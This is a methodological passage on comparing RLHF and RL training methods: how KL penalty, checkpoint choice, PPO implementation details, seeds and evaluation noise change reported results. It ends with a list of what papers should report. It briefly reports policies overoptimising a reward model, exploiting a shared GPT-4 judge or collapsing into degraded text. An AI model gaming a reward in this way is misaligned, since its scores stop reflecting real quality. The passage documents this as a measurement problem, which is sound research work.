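Comparing methods at a single value of the KL penalty, β, can favour one of them. When Xu and colleagues doubled β from 0.1 to 0.2 on HH-RLHF, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.629, while DPO's fell only from 0.611 to 0.597. At the higher setting, PPO would have scored below iterative DPO, which reached 0.678. Giving both methods the same β doesn't solve this, because they can still end up at different KL distances from the reference model. Even at the same distance, they may have optimised the reward to different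 degrees, as Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

Comparisons also depend on how long each policy was trained. Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO policy for three passes over the prompts and tested it along the way. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was still improving at the end, but its GSM8K score peaked after one pass. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions, peaked after half a pass. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score would therefore have given a different policy for each benchmark.

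Lowering the KL penalty raised the AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered the GSM8K score. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval 2, so optimising harder against the reward model produced answers that the judge preferred. Someone who chose settings by AlpacaEval 2 alone would have missed the drop in GSM8K.

The choice between the best and the last checkpoint can reverse a result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used reinforcement learning to train models to write short Python programs. In some runs, they deliberately reversed all the test results for a group of answers 10% of the time. The scores are roughly the share of unit tests passed:

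| Model | Best checkpoint, correct feedback | Best checkpoint, 10% reversed | Last checkpoint, correct feedback | Last checkpoint, 10% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.884 | 0.883 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.658 | 0.651 | 0.505 | 0.542 |

Correct feedback looks better for all three models at the best checkpoint, but worse for two of them at the last one. The Llama result with reversed feedback comes from one run, and most of the other gaps are small. Plesner and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using the same 90 problems on which they report scores, so those scores include some luck. A longer run has more checkpoints to choose from, which has the same effect as trying more settings. They therefore also compare runs at fixed steps.

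### Details of the code

Two programs can both implement PPO and still train very different policies. Xu and colleagues added three common techniques to a basic version, one at a time:

| Version of PPO | Reward on HH-RLHF | Introductory programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| Plus normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| Plus larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
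| Plus a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

An advantage measures how much better an answer scored than PPO predicted, and normalising puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale. A moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty restricts the policy less. Iterative DPO solved 34.2% of these programming problems, so it would have easily beaten basic PPO but lost to the other three versions. The choice of PPO version made little difference on HH-RLHF.

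A published description of a method seldom covers every implementation detail. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, collected 25 such details while repeating OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. They used OpenAI's published preference labels but wrote their own code and trained different models, Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B, with four seeds each. They used one learning rate throughout instead of searching for the best rate at each stage, which made the results less likely to depend on a lucky choice.

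As in the original work, larger models did better. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Several of the details affect how long the summaries are or whether their scores mean anything:

- Programs mark the end of a text with a special token and fill unused space with another. Many use one token for both. Training ignores the filler, so the model never learns to stop.
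- Because the reward model reads its score at the end marker, the program gives a summary without one a fixed score of −1.
- Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO compares an answer's probability before and after an update, and dropout makes the two differ even when nothing has been updated.
- Reward whitening divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation.

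Of these, Huang and colleagues ran a full comparison only for reward whitening. Whitening lowered the win rate, but it also shortened the summaries, and the two versions did about equally well on summaries of the same length. A researcher who changed this one line of code along with the training method could easily mistake the effect on length for an effect of the training method.

Two of the four 1B runs failed through overoptimisation. They reached a higher training objective than the other two, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and some of the text ran together without spaces. A paper based on a single run could have reported either outcome, and one that reported only the best of the four would have hidden the problem. The 1B reward models may be the cause, because they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 77% for the 6.9B reward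 models.

In the same project, Huang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies on the same pairs in the same order. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the reward models on held-out pairs at all three model sizes and with every seed. This may be one reason for PPO's advantage over DPO, but they tested only one value of β, and a more accurate reward doesn't always train a better policy.

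Changes made to speed up training can also affect scores. Ivison and colleagues cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12 by generating answers in larger batches, which meant that the policy was trained on some answers from a slightly older version of itself. The average score fell by 0.6 points, almost as much as PPO's average lead over DPO. They also compared their code with four other public versions of PPO on eight details, and no two versions matched on all eight.

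### What a ground truth does not fix

Some of these problems arise because there is no true score, and others would remain even if there were one. Mathematics and programming tasks help separate the two kinds, because a program can check the answers.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, varying only the random choice of words in the answers. Scores on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems worth 3.3 points each, often moved by several points and sometimes by as much as 15. The researchers call these figures standard deviations, but a score based on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the largest figures are probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

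The researchers recommend averaging at least ten test runs. If a model solves each problem 30% of the time, one run has a standard error of 8.4 points, and averaging ten runs reduces it to 2.6. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points. When the researchers tested several 1.5B models under standard conditions, the claimed gains from reinforcement learning fell within the range of scores the starting model produced by itself. This does not show that reinforcement learning fails in general, since the models were small and had already learned from a much stronger one.

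Repeating the training adds further variation, which differs greatly in size between studies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed moved results about twice as much as the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), programming policies trained with three seeds had standard deviations of 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. Researchers therefore have to measure this variation for their own set-up rather than use a figure from another paper.

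Some of the apparent variation between training runs comes from the test itself. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a model with five different seeds and listed the problems that each version rarely solved. Testing one version twice produced 81% as much disagreement between lists as comparing versions trained with different seeds. Testing the same policy twice takes little compute and shows how much of the variation retraining could explain.

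In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how training results vary for agents, which carry out programming and other computer tasks over many steps. They trained an 8B model with reinforcement learning on eight sources of tasks, keeping everything else fixed. The averages ranged from 14.1 to 21.7, a 7.6-point range that they compare with a variation of 2.0 points between repeated runs.

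That comparison may exaggerate the differences between the sources, because the highest and lowest of eight runs are usually much further apart than two runs are. If 2.0 points is the standard deviation, the scores of eight equally good sources would span about 5.7 points on average. The best source still stands out, 4.3 points ahead of the next. The other seven span only 3.3 points, so their order could easily change in a rerun.

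A checkable score doesn't prevent unfair baselines either. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers in 2025 that claimed gains in reasoning from reinforcement learning. Chandak's team found that the papers had reported much lower scores for the starting models than others had published. When they used the higher scores as the baseline, they did not see the claimed improvements.

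Stoltz and colleagues list several ways this can happen, including different prompt wording, limits on answer length and software that fails to recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model solves half the problems, but the software misses a fifth of its correct answers because they are in the wrong format, so it scores 40%. Training that only teaches the right format would raise the score to 50%, a gain of 10 points with no improvement in mathematics.

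### Why scores cannot be chained

Readers often compare methods that no one has tested together. If one paper finds that A beats DPO by 5 points and another finds that C beats DPO by 3, readers can conclude that A beats C by 2 only if "DPO" means the same policy with the same score in both papers. The HH-RLHF results show that the gap between two methods can vary widely even on the same dataset.

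Unequal tuning in one paper also biases such a chain of comparisons. Suppose all three methods are equally good. If the first paper tried ten settings for A and one for DPO, A gains 2.3 points over DPO by luck, as in the earlier example. If the second paper tried three settings for each method, C gains nothing over DPO. A then appears 2.3 points better than C.

Random errors also add up. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points per run, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 2.1 points. Chaining two such differences involves four runs and raises the standard error to 3.0 points, so A's 2-point lead would mean little even if both papers had been fair. If both papers had used the same saved DPO policy and the same test results for it, its error would cancel and the standard error would be 2.1 points again.

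Comparing two methods by their win rates against a shared baseline requires a further assumption, such as the Bradley–Terry model. If method A wins 60% of comparisons with DPO and method C wins 55%, the model predicts that A will win 55% of comparisons with C. But preferences can form cycles, which the model doesn't allow, and different judges or prompts can change either win rate. It is more reliable for one group to train both methods, or at least for one judge to compare the two finished policies directly.

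### What a paper needs to report

Another group needs enough detail to rerun a comparison and to tell a real disagreement from ordinary variation. A paper should therefore provide:

- the exact starting model, and which models or people wrote the labelled answers
- the version of the dataset, any filtering, and the training prompts for each method
- every setting tried for each method, including pilot runs, with the computing time and the score used to choose between them
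- the rule for choosing a checkpoint, fixed in advance, and the score of the last checkpoint as well as the best
- the KL divergence of each finished policy from its starting point, ideally with scores at several distances
- the score of every final run, including failures, using seeds that played no part in the tuning
- the variation between training runs, reported separately from the variation between tests of one policy
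- the code and software versions, including batch sizes, how rewards are scaled and how the program handles unfinished answers
- the finished policies' answers and the judge's verdicts, so that others can apply a different judge or correct for length

Few laboratories can run each method 18 times when each run takes three days. With two or three runs, they can still publish every score and avoid naming a winner when the difference between methods is no larger than the spread between runs. Huang and colleagues released the trained models and training logs for all four seeds at each size, including the two runs that failed, so other groups can study the failures without reproducing them first.
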